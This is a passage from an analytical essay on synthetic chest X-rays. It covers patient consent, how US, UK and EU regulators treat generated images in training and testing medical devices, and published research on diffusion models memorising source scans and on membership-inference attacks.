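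POLHIS, another respondent to the consultation, objected that outcomes would vary with the timing of a request and the size of the dataset, and asked for guidance to avoid "perceptions of unequal treatment". Under the draft, though, the rare-disease patient may have a separate right to object where the hospital relies on public interest or legitimate interest, and the Board names having a rare disease as a personal circumstance that the hospital should weigh.

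Supporters of generated images can fairly point out that withdrawal has always had limits. Nobody recalls a published study because one participant changes their mind. The Board accepts this for anonymised data, but says researchers should tell people beforehand that they won't be able to withdraw their data later. With a generator, a refusal is sure to work only before training, so a hospital following this advice would need to tell patients before then.

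The European Health Data Space gives patients a choice at roughly the right point. Under the regulation, researchers can apply for access to health data without asking each patient, and the permitted purposes include training and testing algorithms. But Article 71 lets anyone opt out of this secondary use without giving a reason, subject to some public-interest exceptions. These rules apply to most kinds of data from 26 March 2029. Opting out keeps a patient's identifiable data out of projects that get their permits later, but it does not undo permits that authorities have already granted. A hospital could also train a generator on its own scans without going through the scheme, and the opt-out would not necessarily stop it.

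### What patients and the public have told researchers

Morton's *Patients support AI in radiology, but not as a standalone reader* describes the most relevant survey, in which 1,041 radiology patients at Beaumont Hospital in Dublin filled in a 16-item questionnaire. According to Silverberg, who covered the results for the Radiological Society of North America, 70.9% were willing to share anonymised images for training AI. In the same survey, 54% wanted to give written consent before AI helped to interpret their own scans, and fewer than 10% thought that a poster or leaflet would be enough. The patients seem to have been more comfortable sharing their images to train AI than having AI read them. The questions were about real scans, though, and people might feel differently about a generator that can keep producing images indefinitely.

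Surveys on health data in general have found similar results. *Stakeholders’ perceptions of personal health data sharing*, a review of earlier research, found more acceptance than opposition to sharing without explicit consent. In one UK study, 76% of participants were willing and 20% were opposed. In Singapore, 64% would let institutions have de-identified data without asking them about each study. Opinion was more evenly split in a survey of runners in Germany, where 42% were unconcerned about sharing without their consent and 35% were unwilling to accept it. The Singapore researchers concluded that trust depended more on who would use the data, and for what, than on the consent procedure.

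*Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* reports on eight UK focus groups whose participants considered anonymisation essential but doubted that it was reliable, especially for rare conditions. They generally trusted universities and suspected companies of putting profit first, though many would accept a company's involvement if it clearly benefited patients. A hospital is therefore unlikely to reassure patients just by telling them that the images are anonymous, particularly if the images are going to a company.

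Only one of these projects asked people about synthetic data. For *Discussing Data*, Nollett, Lugg-Widger and colleagues invited 44 members of the UK public to four online workshops in 2024, and 37 took part. The participants heard from experts, argued in small groups and helped write ten recommendations for organisations that release synthetic data. *Listening to the Public*, a summary from IJPDS, the journal that published the work, lists requests for real case studies, clear explanations of purpose, and controls on access and misuse. Nollett said that people were willing to engage with the subject if they got honest information and a real say in how researchers use the technology.

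The workshops dealt with "low-fidelity" tables, which keep a dataset's columns and the spread of values in each, but little of how the columns relate to one another. An image generator mainly has to preserve relationships, because the content of an X-ray lies in how its pixels relate to one another. The organisers also chose participants from 138 volunteers for diversity rather than representativeness. The workshops are therefore decent evidence that ordinary people can deal with the subject, but weak evidence of what they would think about generated scans.

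Together, the studies support notice, limits on use and public involvement more than signed consent from every source patient. "Governing synthetic data in medical research: the time is now", an article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, has a similar emphasis. Daniela Boraschi, Mihaela van der Schaar, Alessia Costa and Richard Milne want doctors, ethicists, machine-learning researchers and the public to develop standards together, and soon. Engineering Biology in Cambridge, a research centre at their university, groups their concerns under data quality, privacy, equity, and transparency and accountability, with no separate heading for individual consent.

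## The case for judging generated images by their use in a medical device

Device regulators start with how a device will perform on future patients. When a woman with a cough goes to a hospital in Leeds and a pneumonia detector reads her chest X-ray, whether it is right matters much more to her than whether it learned from real or generated images. On this view, there is little point in asking whether synthetic X-rays are acceptable in general. The company selling the detector has to show that the particular set it used is good enough for a stated job.

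Aviation regulators approve a flight simulator for particular kinds of training after comparing it with the aircraft. A simulator that is fine for practising radio procedures may be no use for practising landings. Synthetic images also vary in what they are good for. A synthetic X-ray with a slightly misshapen rib could be adequate for training a detector to find fluid in the lungs, but unsuitable for testing one that looks for broken ribs.

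Judging images by their use also means checking real scans. In its January 2025 draft guidance, the FDA warns that software can learn to identify something other than the disease if the photographs of melanomas include a ruler, or if one machine took all the images of diseased patients. A rule against synthetic data would not exclude these images, because they are real. Testing the software on patients from other hospitals could reveal this fault, as well as faults caused by a bad image generator.

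### What the FDA asks for

The draft covers devices that read scans, but it gives synthetic data only two sentences and a footnote. The FDA recommends but does not require that makers who rely on such data explain "how the data were generated and why they are fit-for-purpose". The draft sets no test or level of realism that synthetic images must meet.

In the draft, the FDA asks makers to assess whether real-world data, such as records from routine care, are relevant and reliable. This gives a better idea of what "fit for purpose" might involve, and a company could reasonably apply both tests to synthetic X-rays. The images would be relevant if they represented the disease, patients and equipment that the detector will encounter in use, and reliable if they had correct labels and no invented anatomy.

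The more demanding recommendations apply to all data, whatever their origin. The FDA wants makers to keep test data independent of the training data, for example by using hospitals that supplied no training data, and inaccessible to the people developing the model. It considers one site generally too few to represent the intended patients and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Makers should also report how the device performs by sex, age, race and other relevant characteristics, and describe the scanners and imaging protocols used to collect the data. If they test on foreign patients, they should explain how those patients and their medical care compare with those in the United States.

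These recommendations guard against a detector learning the quirks of one scanner or clinic instead of the signs of disease. If the test images have the same quirks, the detector will still score well and nobody will notice the problem.

Most of this guidance assumes that each image shows a particular person and was taken at a particular place on a particular machine. A RoentGen-v2 X-ray has no hospital, date or scanner of its own. The closest substitute is the archive that the generator learned from, so the half a million images that Moroianu and colleagues released arguably count as coming from one site, in Boston. An X-ray from Nano Banana, the general-purpose generator that Peng and colleagues used, can't be traced to even one site.

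Labels raise a similar problem. The FDA asks for a "reference standard", meaning the best available truth about each patient's condition. For a real X-ray, this could be the agreed opinion of several radiologists, and the agency would want to know how many took part, whether they worked blind and how often they disagreed. For a generated X-ray, the label usually starts as the developer's prompt, such as "pneumonia". Radiologists could check whether the image shows pneumonia, but that would reduce the saving that made synthetic images attractive. Physics-based simulation does better because the researcher knows the right label from the start.

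None of this rules out synthetic test images. The request for an explanation covers both training and test data, and the FDA encourages companies with novel validation methods to discuss their plans with it early. But a company will find it far easier to justify synthetic training images than synthetic test images.

The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. FDA's device centre made finalising it only a second-tier priority in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. The agency has moved it to the top tier for fiscal 2027, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). In the meantime, companies preparing submissions have to work from the 2025 text.

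### Synthetic cases in the 2026 discussion paper

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that contain generative AI, which would include software that drafts radiology reports or answers patients' questions. The pneumonia detector learned from generated images but only produces a judgement about an X-ray, so it isn't one of these devices. The paper is still relevant because in it the FDA considers how far synthetic cases can help test a device.

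FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* has no regulatory force. The agency states on the paper's web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect in future submissions. Comments closed on 19 October 2026. FDA had received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, a news item from RAPS, a society for regulatory-affairs professionals.

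The FDA is considering two stages of testing before sale. The first is benchmarking, in which a maker runs the device on standard sets of cases outside the clinic. The law firm WSGR reports that synthetic data, simulations and virtual patients could support this testing. The FDA has asked the industry how makers should account for the differences between synthetic and real data, but has not offered an answer.

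The second stage is clinical confirmation, which checks the device in real or realistic conditions. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists five approaches:

- retrospective evaluation on real patient inputs
- shadow deployment, where the device runs in a clinic but nobody acts on its output
- standardised patient interactions, with trained actors
- review of cases by clinicians
- prospective studies

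Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that, in the first of these approaches, synthetic cases may supplement the real inputs where data are scarce. This is a consultancy's paraphrase, and Lenz's summary of the same approach mentions only real inputs. Even if the paraphrase is accurate, synthetic cases would supplement real patients' data, not replace it, in the least demanding of the five approaches.

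Innolitics quotes the FDA as saying that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) concludes that the agency does not intend to create a separate standard of evidence for these products, and that makers will have to evaluate the finished device, whatever general-purpose model it is built on. The same reasoning would apply to an image generator. If radiologists can't tell its X-rays from real ones, that is a good result for the generator, but it isn't evidence that a detector trained on those images works.

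The FDA also asks whether qualified third parties could hold test data that developers never see. If a neutral body kept a large collection of real chest X-rays for this purpose, a company with no hospital partner could test its device on them and would have less need to generate synthetic ones.

The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics has promoted this trade-off since 2024, with a proposal to check devices every night on synthetic test data tailored to each site. It sells regulatory services to device makers, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested a similar trade-off before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Some patients would be affected by a detector's weaknesses before the regulator learned of them.

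### Britain's four levels of reliance

The most detailed treatment of synthetic data in devices is the report by Reich and colleagues, from the MHRA and PHG Foundation's expert group. The report is not official MHRA guidance and excludes synthetic images from its scope, though it says some of its principles may inform future guidance on them. Applying it to X-rays is therefore an analogy, which works better for some parts of the report than others.

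The group starts by asking how much the evidence for a device leans on synthetic data, and distinguishes four levels:

1. Synthetic data supplement a real dataset that is already large.
2. They fill gaps in real data, alongside expert knowledge or mechanistic modelling, which simulates the underlying process.
3. The maker uses interpolation or "boosting" to create more data where real data are limited.
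4. The maker relies mainly on synthetic data, without further real-world evidence or adjustment by experts.

These levels apply quite well to images. Peng and colleagues trained a classifier only on X-rays generated by Nano Banana, which puts it at level 4 for training, although they tested it on real X-rays. A developer who added simulated CT scans to a modest real collection would be at level 2.

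RoentGen-v2 is harder to assign to a level. A company that added its images to tens of thousands of real X-rays could say it was supplementing a large dataset, which is level 1. But the generator's many X-rays of Hispanic patients are based on a few thousand real ones, so for those patients the company is boosting limited data, which is level 3. A single level for the whole device would hide this difference, so a maker would do better to state a level for each important group of patients.

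Reich and colleagues advise makers to rely less on synthetic data as the risk of the device rises. That risk depends on how strongly the software influences a decision and on what happens if the decision is wrong. A detector that moves suspicious X-rays to the top of a radiologist's queue can do some harm if it misses a case and pushes it to the bottom. A detector that clears patients to go home before any radiologist looks at their X-rays can do much more harm. By this reasoning, the second detector needs stronger proof even if both use the same model, trained on the same images.

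The group argues that, in most cases, a maker should not base its regulatory evidence on synthetic data alone without a very strong justification, and that a maker who does so should spell out the limitations. It calls unseen real-world data the gold standard for testing a device before sale, but accepts that a synthetic test set may sometimes be appropriate if the maker can justify it. Synthetic test sets are most plausible for rare or extreme cases. For example, a developer may never collect enough X-rays of pneumonia in patients with one lung, and generated ones could at least show whether the detector does something absurd.

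Regulators may also accept some gaps in the evidence if the maker fills them after the device goes on sale. The group encourages makers to collect performance data throughout the five years before recertification, and to do more if they relied heavily on synthetic data. It adds that synthetic data should improve the evidence, not merely reassure people. A company learns almost nothing about its detector by generating another 100,000 X-rays of the kind the detector already handles well.

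### Fidelity, representativeness and transparency

According to Reich and colleagues, whether regulators can accept synthetic data depends on three principles. Fidelity is how well the data capture the properties of real data. Representativeness means the data reflect the full range of patients the device is meant for. Transparency means explaining how and why the maker generated the data, and on what assumptions.

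The expectation of transparency applies to generated images almost unchanged. A company using RoentGen-v2's X-rays could name the source archive, describe the prompts and report how many of them the developers' software rejected. A company using Nano Banana could disclose little beyond its prompts, because it doesn't know which medical images the generator was trained on.

Fidelity is harder to assess for images. For tables, the group suggests comparing real and synthetic data one variable at a time, then checking the relationships between variables. An X-ray has pixels rather than variables of that kind, and the average brightness of every pixel could closely match the real archive even if one generated image in twenty lacked a collarbone. The principle still holds for images, but developers need other tests.

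On representativeness, the group's most useful question for image developers is how they tell acceptable extrapolation from unsafe generalisation. RoentGen-v2 extrapolates by design, because its prompts attach one patient's findings to other kinds of people. An image might show a young man's pattern of disease in an old woman's chest, which is sometimes harmless but sometimes produces lungs that no old woman would have. The developers' software checked the patient's apparent age, race and sex, but not whether the disease looked right for such a patient.

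The group also asks makers whether their synthetic datasets are independent enough of the other data used to train the device, and how they avoid reusing synthetic data across training and testing. It warns of "model collapse", in which models get worse as developers repeatedly train them on other models' output. Releasing an image generator to the public makes such repeated training more likely to happen by accident, because a second team may train its own generator on a collection that includes the first generator's X-rays, and a third team may build on the second team's work.

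### Fidelity before privacy

Defenders of source patients are most likely to object to Reich and colleagues' advice on privacy. Reich and colleagues acknowledge that fidelity and privacy often conflict. For medical devices, they would prioritise fidelity over techniques such as suppressing unusual values or differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model. They would instead protect patients by allowing only authorised users to access the synthetic data.

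A technique that limits any one patient's influence on generated images may also blur the faint shadow of an early pneumonia, and a detector trained on those images may then miss that shadow in the clinic. Patients whose scans are in the archive would gain some privacy, but patients being diagnosed would face a higher risk of missed disease. Keeping the images accurate and restricting access to them seems to protect both groups.

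But patients' privacy then depends on controlling access to the collection. A generator can learn what early pneumonia looks like and produce realistic images of it without memorising anyone's X-ray. However, a developer who drops the privacy techniques loses one defence against memorisation, and a replica in the collection would show a real patient's chest to every authorised user. The group's advice also concerns what device regulators should want, so a hospital could not use it to excuse a breach of confidentiality or data protection law.

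Controlled access would end free downloads of image sets like RoentGen-v2's. A team in a country with few digitised scans would have to apply to whoever held the images. Warren's case study recommends similar controls for synthetic lung cancer records. So people who care mainly about source patients and people who care mainly about devices can agree on restricted access, but both would lose much of the easy sharing that made synthetic images appealing.

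### What European law requires

The EU's rules are binding, but they deal with synthetic data only indirectly. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires makers to carry out a clinical evaluation, with enough clinical evidence to show that a device is safe and delivers its intended benefit. The Regulation defines clinical data as information about safety or performance that comes from using a device. The permitted sources are clinical investigations, published studies, other reported clinical experience and follow-up after sale.

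The Regulation does not mention synthetic data, and results from generated X-rays fit this definition poorly. Running the detector on such images looks more like simulated use, which the Regulation lists among the tests that makers do before clinical evaluation. Article 61(10) lets a maker rely on non-clinical testing alone if it can justify why clinical data would not be appropriate. That would be hard to argue for a pneumonia detector, because hospitals take real chest X-rays every day. A maker of software for a disease with forty known patients would have a stronger case, but it would still have to explain why it couldn't test on some of them.

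The AI Act adds rules about the data themselves. Diagnostic software generally needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies devices, which makes it "high-risk" under the Act. Article 10 therefore applies to the data that makers use for training, validation and testing. (The Act uses "validation" to mean evaluating and tuning a model during development, not showing that the finished device works.) The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the device's purpose. Makers must record where the data came from, look for biases and gaps, and take account of where people will use the device. A company selling a detector in Portugal would therefore have to consider whether X-rays generated from a Boston archive suit Portuguese patients and scanners.

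As adopted in 2024, Article 10 mentions synthetic data once, in a rule about sensitive personal data such as ethnicity or health. A maker may use such data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias, but only if it can't do so effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data". Legislators evidently saw synthetic data as something to try before using real people's sensitive information. Under Article 10, adding synthetic images doesn't automatically make a dataset representative, so the maker still has to show that it is.

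EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed removing medical devices from the products to which Article 10 applies directly. Until August 2028, the main law governing device makers in the EU is the Medical Device Regulation, which focuses on evidence about the device and contains much less about training data.

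### The detector with generated images only in training

The case is easier if the company trains its pneumonia detector on RoentGen-v2's synthetic X-rays and tests it only on real ones. Regulators have good reason to be relaxed about this.

In the United States, the company would describe the generator, its source archive, the prompts and the images the developers discarded. It would explain why the remaining images are fit for training, perhaps by showing that adding them improved results on real X-rays. Under the draft guidance, it should also identify and justify any important difference between its training and test data, and the difference here is very large.

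The company would then run the most important test, on real X-rays from at least three American hospitals, none of them in the Boston archive. It would keep these X-rays away from its developers, and radiologists would establish which patients had pneumonia. If the generated images showed pneumonia inaccurately, the detector would probably perform poorly on these patients, and the company would find out before the device went on sale. In Britain, the company could use the results to argue for level 1 or level 3, depending on the patients. In the EU, results from real patients would count towards its clinical evaluation.

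Moroianu and colleagues' test on real X-rays from several institutions shows that such a trial is feasible. But theirs was a research study, and a company would have to test its own finished product. If the company used public datasets, it would also need to show that its developers had not already tuned the detector on them.

Testing on real patients is weakest for the groups where synthetic images could help most. A developer that generates X-rays of a group because it has few real ones may also have few real ones to test with. Suppose the test set includes 30 Hispanic patients with pneumonia and the detector finds 27 of them. That is 90%, but with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%, so the detector could be good or could miss a quarter of cases. Generated images therefore move the shortage of patients from training to testing, where fixing it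 takes more real patients or monitoring after sale.

A good result also doesn't show how the company treated the source patients. The detector could pass in every hospital even if its training set contained replicas of Boston patients' scans. Device regulators can fairly say that privacy law and ethics committees deal with that, but the company may never have dealt with an ethics committee. The FDA also defines synthetic data as containing no real information about individuals, so a reviewer who takes the definition at face value has no reason to ask about the source patients.

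Researchers who release a set of images without making a device, as Moroianu and colleagues did, may fall outside device law altogether. No regulator has to decide whether the set is suitable in general, because it has no single purpose. Each company that downloads the images has to show that they suit its own product, and a company building a tuberculosis detector can't rely on another company's evidence for a pneumonia detector.

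### The detector with generated images in the test set

If the company can't get enough real X-rays, it might also test the detector on generated ones. The worst way to do this would also be the simplest, which is to train on most of RoentGen-v2's images and test on the rest. Suppose the generator tends to add a slight haze at the edge of the image whenever the prompt mentions pneumonia. The detector learns to look for the haze, finds it in the test images too and scores almost perfectly. It could then miss pneumonia in Leeds, where patients' X-rays have no such haze. The ruler beside the melanoma caused the same problem, and the FDA demands independent test data to prevent it.

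Using a second generator for the test images would help only if it was trained on images from different patients. Two generators trained on the Boston archive could share gaps. A general-purpose model such as Nano Banana may have been trained on public medical images that include the company's own training data, and the company cannot check this.

A large synthetic test set can also make a device's results look more certain than they are. The FDA asks device makers to give a confidence interval with each performance figure. If a detector finds 90% of pneumonia cases in a test with 100 real ones, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. With 10,000 generated cases, it shrinks to about 0.6 points. But the smaller margin applies only to images from the same generator, and doesn't account for the chance that the generator depicts pneumonia inaccurately.

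A standard result in statistics shows how little anyone can guarantee from such a test. Let $R_{\text{real}}$ be the detector's error rate on real patients and $R_{\text{syn}}$ its error rate on generated images. Then

$$\left|R_{\text{real}} - R_{\text{syn}}\right| \le d$$

where $d$ measures how much the two kinds of image and their labels differ overall, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). If $d$ were close to zero, the synthetic test would be as good as a real one. But suppose a piece of software, shown an equal mix, can tell generated X-rays from real ones 90% of the time. Then $d$ is at least 0.8. A detector that makes errors on 5% of the generated images could, as far as this formula goes, make them on 85% of real ones.

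The true gap may be tiny, because the software may be picking up differences that have nothing to do with pneumonia. But to find out, the company has to run the detector on real patients' scans, which it hoped to avoid. The FDA's question about how synthetic data differ from real data is therefore hard to answer from synthetic data alone.

Under the current rules, a test made up entirely of generated X-rays would face serious trouble in the US, the UK and the EU. An American company would struggle to describe its test sites or to show that its test data were independent. The British expert group would want a very strong justification, which would be hard to give for ordinary pneumonia. In the EU, the company would need to explain why it had no clinical data for one of the most common uses of an X-ray machine.

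A mixed test set is easier to defend if the company keeps the results for real and generated cases separate. Suppose the detector finds 160 of 200 real cases of pneumonia (80%) and 1,710 of 1,800 generated ones (95%). The pooled figure is 93.5%, which is high mainly because most of the cases are generated. If the company reports the real patients first and the generated cases separately, as a check on rare situations, the regulator can see both the 80% and how the detector performs on cases the hospitals could not supply.

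## Can patients be re-identified from generated images?

A generated X-ray has no name attached, but a patient whose X-ray was used to train the generator can still lose her privacy in three ways. The generator may output a replica of her X-ray. Someone who already has her X-ray may work out that it was in the training set, an attack called membership inference. Someone may also match a replica to another X-ray labelled with her name.

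An ordinary download of generated images can contain a replica, so no attack is needed to obtain one. Membership inference requires a copy of the patient's scan and, in most experiments, access to the generator. Matching a replica to a patient requires a named scan of the same person. A set of images can therefore be safe from one of these risks but not another.

### Replicas of source scans

The early evidence came from general image models. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes, Nasr et al., 2023) tested whether Stable Diffusion, which was trained on 160 million pictures, reproduced any of them. The researchers took the 350,000 pictures with the most duplicates in the training set and generated 500 images from each one's caption. Different random starts should produce different pictures, so they treated ten or more near-identical results as a sign of memorisation.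 They recovered over a hundred near-exact copies from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, including photographs of identifiable people.

That is a small yield, given that the researchers chose the captions most likely to work. But hospital archives are much smaller (RoentGen-v2's training set had 68,000 X-rays), so a generator may train on each image many more times.

Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, tested medical generators directly. They trained diffusion models on four sets of scans and had each one produce as many images as it had learned from. A second network then looked for copies. It reduced every scan to a short list of numbers, and had learned to give nearly the same list to a scan and to its flipped, rotated or re-contrasted versions. These are the results for the generator design that radiologists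 rated best overall:

| Source scans | Scans used in training | Source scans memorised | Outputs flagged as copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart CT (small blocks around plaques) | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| X-ray | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

"Copy" here includes near-copies as well as exact ones. Two experts graded 50 of the flagged X-rays. One judged 6 to be exact copies and the other judged 13, and each said 6 were not copies. They judged the rest to be copies with minor differences, such as a missing wire or small blood vessel. The heart CT copies were closer, with one expert grading 16 of 25 as exact and the other grading 22.

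The detector also raises false alarms. When the team compared 10,000 generated X-rays with real ones that weren't used to train the generator, the detector marked 5.9% of those real X-rays as memorised. So perhaps a quarter of the source X-rays had a generated double too close to be explained by chance, and a minority of those doubles were exact. That share is well below the headline figure but still far too high for a release that a hospital describes as anonymous.

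A GAN trained on the same X-rays produced reasonable images and no genuine copies. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) cites a similar comparison by Akbar and colleagues, in which diffusion models were more likely than a GAN to memorise brain MRIs and chest X-rays, particularly when the datasets were small. The field's move from GANs to diffusion models may therefore be making replicas more common.

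### Newer tests, with and without copying

*CheXGenBench* (Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 chest X-ray generators. The team trained nine on 237,388 X-rays from the same Boston collection that RoentGen-v2 used, and used two ready-made. For each of 2,000 source scans, they gave the generator the scan's own caption ten times and kept the output closest to the scan. A network trained to recognise two X-rays of the same patient scored each source scan and its closest output from 0 to 1. Depending on the generator, between 196 and 498 of the 2,000 scans (10% to 25%) had an output that scored above 0.85, the team's threshold for high risk. Images showing disease scored higher than healthy ones.

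The team also found that pairs of real X-rays from the same patient scored 0.59 on average, barely more than the worst generator's 0.572. They conclude that an average synthetic image carries a similar risk to a real scan. This conclusion goes too far, because the generators' scores come from the best of ten attempts, and a network that gives real pairs only 0.59 is not recognising patients very reliably in this collection. A comparison with patients whose X-rays were not used to train the generator would be better, but the main results don't include one.

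Other recent studies found little copying. *CRAFT* (2026), which describes a way of fine-tuning medical image generators, compared each output's distance from its nearest training image with its distance from its nearest unseen test image. The two distances were almost equal on four datasets, as one would expect from a generator that had learned general features. In *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026), generators trained on small datasets reproduced their training images, but they began to produce new images instead when the training set reached around 5,000 images.

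These results conflict less than they seem to. One of *CRAFT*'s checks for near-duplicates covered 200 chest X-rays. If 1 output in 1,000 were a replica, a sample of that size would contain none about 82% of the time. The check found two near-duplicates, as it did for a rival method, and *CRAFT* concluded that its own method had no special problem. The check uses a crude image fingerprint that may confuse similar chests, but the two matches are still 1% of the sample, and a radiologist should review them.

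5,000 images is not a safe minimum either. That experiment used tiny benchmark images and trained every generator for 30,000 steps, so each image was repeated fewer times in larger training sets. Dar and colleagues trained for 200,000 steps and found copies of about a third of 10,000 X-rays.

### What raises memorisation

A high-capacity diffusion model trained on few source scans can denoise them well just by memorizing them.

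Dar and colleagues trained X-ray generators on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 scans, keeping the number of passes over each scan the same. The share of scans memorised fell from about 54% to 33% to 18%, but the number memorised rose from roughly 2,700 to 3,300 to 3,500. A hospital that trains on more scans therefore reduces the risk to each patient, but not necessarily the number of patients exposed. When the team instead fixed the total amount of training, which meant fewer passes over each of the 20,000 scans, the share fell to 5.7%, about the detector's false-alarm rate.

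Longer training increased memorisation in every dataset. For the X-ray generator, the usual measure of image quality stopped improving after about 33,000 steps, while the number of memorised scans kept rising. The researchers note that this measure is unreliable, but it suggests that much of the later training increased memorisation without improving the images.

Repetition also matters because generators are far more likely to memorise duplicated pictures, which is why Nasr and colleagues focused on them. In a hospital, the repeats may be different images of the same patient. Someone in intensive care might have a chest X-ray every morning for two weeks, all showing the same ribs.

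Captions can also help a generator retrieve a particular scan. Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*, review evidence that generators conditioned on captions or labels memorise more, even when the labels are random. *Ensuring data protection for eye images* reports that memorisation seems to affect conditioned and fine-tuned models especially. RoentGen-v2 is both, and its prompts drew on the reports it was trained on. Other researchers deliberately provoke replicas under similar conditions, so its output deserves a careful check.

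The rows of underscores that replace identifying details in the Boston reports may have increased the privacy risk. Dutt (2025), in *The Devil is in the Prompts*, found signs that captions with this marker were the most memorised, and that the marker contributed more than any other word. The evidence is indirect, because the test measured how strongly a caption steered the generator and how similar its outputs were to each other, but did not compare them with the source scans. Replacing or deleting the marker when generating images made little difference. Dutt recommends varying the markers or rewriting the captions before training.

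Patients with rare conditions are probably at greater risk. Scardace and colleagues review evidence that generators are more likely to memorise images from under-represented classes. Dar and colleagues suspect the same of unusual scans but did not test this. If they are right, the average risk across the whole archive will understate the risk to small groups, whose scans developers most want to supplement with synthetic ones.

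### How auditors find replicas, and what they miss

Most audits compare every generated image $\hat{x}$ with every source scan $x_i$ and keep the highest similarity:

$$s(\hat{x})=\max_i\ \mathrm{sim}(\hat{x},x_i)$$

If $s(\hat{x})$ exceeds a threshold, the auditor treats the image as a possible replica. Choosing the threshold is difficult because healthy chests look alike. Dar and colleagues based theirs on how closely real scans from outside the training set resembled the source scans.

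Some teams then check the closest pairs by eye. For *Expert Validation of Synthetic Cervical Spine Radiographs* (2025), two authors separately examined the 100 most similar pairs of real and generated neck X-rays, looking for near-identical vertebrae, soft tissue or scanning artefacts. This is a sensible check for blatant copying, but it depends on the software's ranking, so reviewers won't see a mirror-image copy if the software gives it a low similarity score.

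Scardace and colleagues tested how well detectors find generated images that copy training images. They trained a generator on 2,195 brain MRI slices and deliberately encouraged it to memorise them, including by repeating slices and giving each one a unique caption. Three experts then sorted 8,780 pairs of real and generated slices into unrelated, near-duplicate and exact duplicate. When the team flipped the images, rotated them slightly or changed their contrast, none of the detectors from other groups identified more than 3.4% of the exact duplicates as exact. A standard pixel comparison, which had identified 78% before these changes, identified none. The team's new detector identified 58%.

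Dar and colleagues' own method was among the detectors that failed. After being retrained on the brain slices, it identified fewer than 2% of the exact duplicates. On the original X-rays, it had found 83% of the copies that a human labeller picked out. Finding no copies is therefore little evidence that none exist until somebody has tested the detector on known copies of the same kind of scan.

Detectors can also wrongly flag harmless images. Koeken, Ziller and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Consistency*, tested filters on the output of RoentGen, the forerunner of RoentGen-v2. The filters wrongly flagged 77% to 84% of real X-rays from patients who had never been in the training set. The team also gave the generator exact training captions to provoke near-copies. The filter linked 8,656 of the resulting images to the right patient but missed 775, including many that were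 visibly similar to the original. Ten versions of the filter, which differed only in their random starting point, all agreed on fewer than half of 100,000 images.

Average similarity to the source scans can hide replicas. Suppose a hospital releases 100,000 synthetic X-rays and 100 of them, or 1 in 1,000, are replicas. If ordinary outputs have a similarity of 0.60 to their nearest source scan and replicas 0.99, the average for the whole release is 0.6004, almost the same as the 0.60 for a release with no replicas. A radiologist who checked 100 images at random would have about a 90% chance of missing every replica. The hospital has to look at the most similar pairs of synthetic and source images across the whole release. It should also count the patients involved, because the 100 replicas could show anywhere from one to 100 people.

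### Working out who was in the training set

Membership inference can do harm even if the generator never produces a replica. Suppose a clinic trains a generator only on scans of patients with HIV. Anyone who can show that a person's scan was in the training set learns that the person has HIV. *LOGAN* (2017), an early study of these attacks, made the same point about health images.

*Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Tokuoka and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that tests whether a medical scan was used to train an image generator. The attacker adds noise to the scan and has the generator remove it. Generators tend to restore scans from their training set more accurately, so a good restoration suggests that the scan was in the set. The attack excludes blank areas, which any generator restores easily, and the finest detail, which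 all generators restore badly.

The attack reached an AUROC of 0.971 on chest X-rays and 0.926 on brain MRI. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it identified 41% of the X-rays and 33% of the brain MRI slices used in training.

The conditions favoured the attacker, though. The team trained the X-ray generator for 300,000 steps, in batches of 64, on about 3,600 images, so training used each image more than 5,000 times, compared with 20 times in Dutt and colleagues' work. In the brain test, the scans from outside the training set all came from a different institution, so the attack may have worked partly by distinguishing between hospitals. The attacker also needs to run the generator step by step, which *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes as the mainstream assumption in this research. Anyone can do that with an openly released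 generator such as RoentGen-v2.

Keeping the generator private may not be enough to protect patients. In *Synthetic is all you need*, Guépin, Meeus and colleagues (2023) used only the released synthetic data to infer whether a person's record was in the generator's training data. They worked with tables of records, so their result may not carry over to X-rays. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023) also inferred membership without access to the generator's internals, and they warn that the people most exposed may belong to under-represented groups. Their method was not specific to medical images either.

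In all of these attacks, the attacker starts with a scan of the person, and people who hold a patient's scan often already know the diagnosis. The danger is greatest when being in the training set reveals something that the scan doesn't. Patients could also use the same technique to gather evidence that a company had trained its generator on their X-rays without permission, and *LOGAN* suggests that regulators could do the same.

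### From a replica to a name

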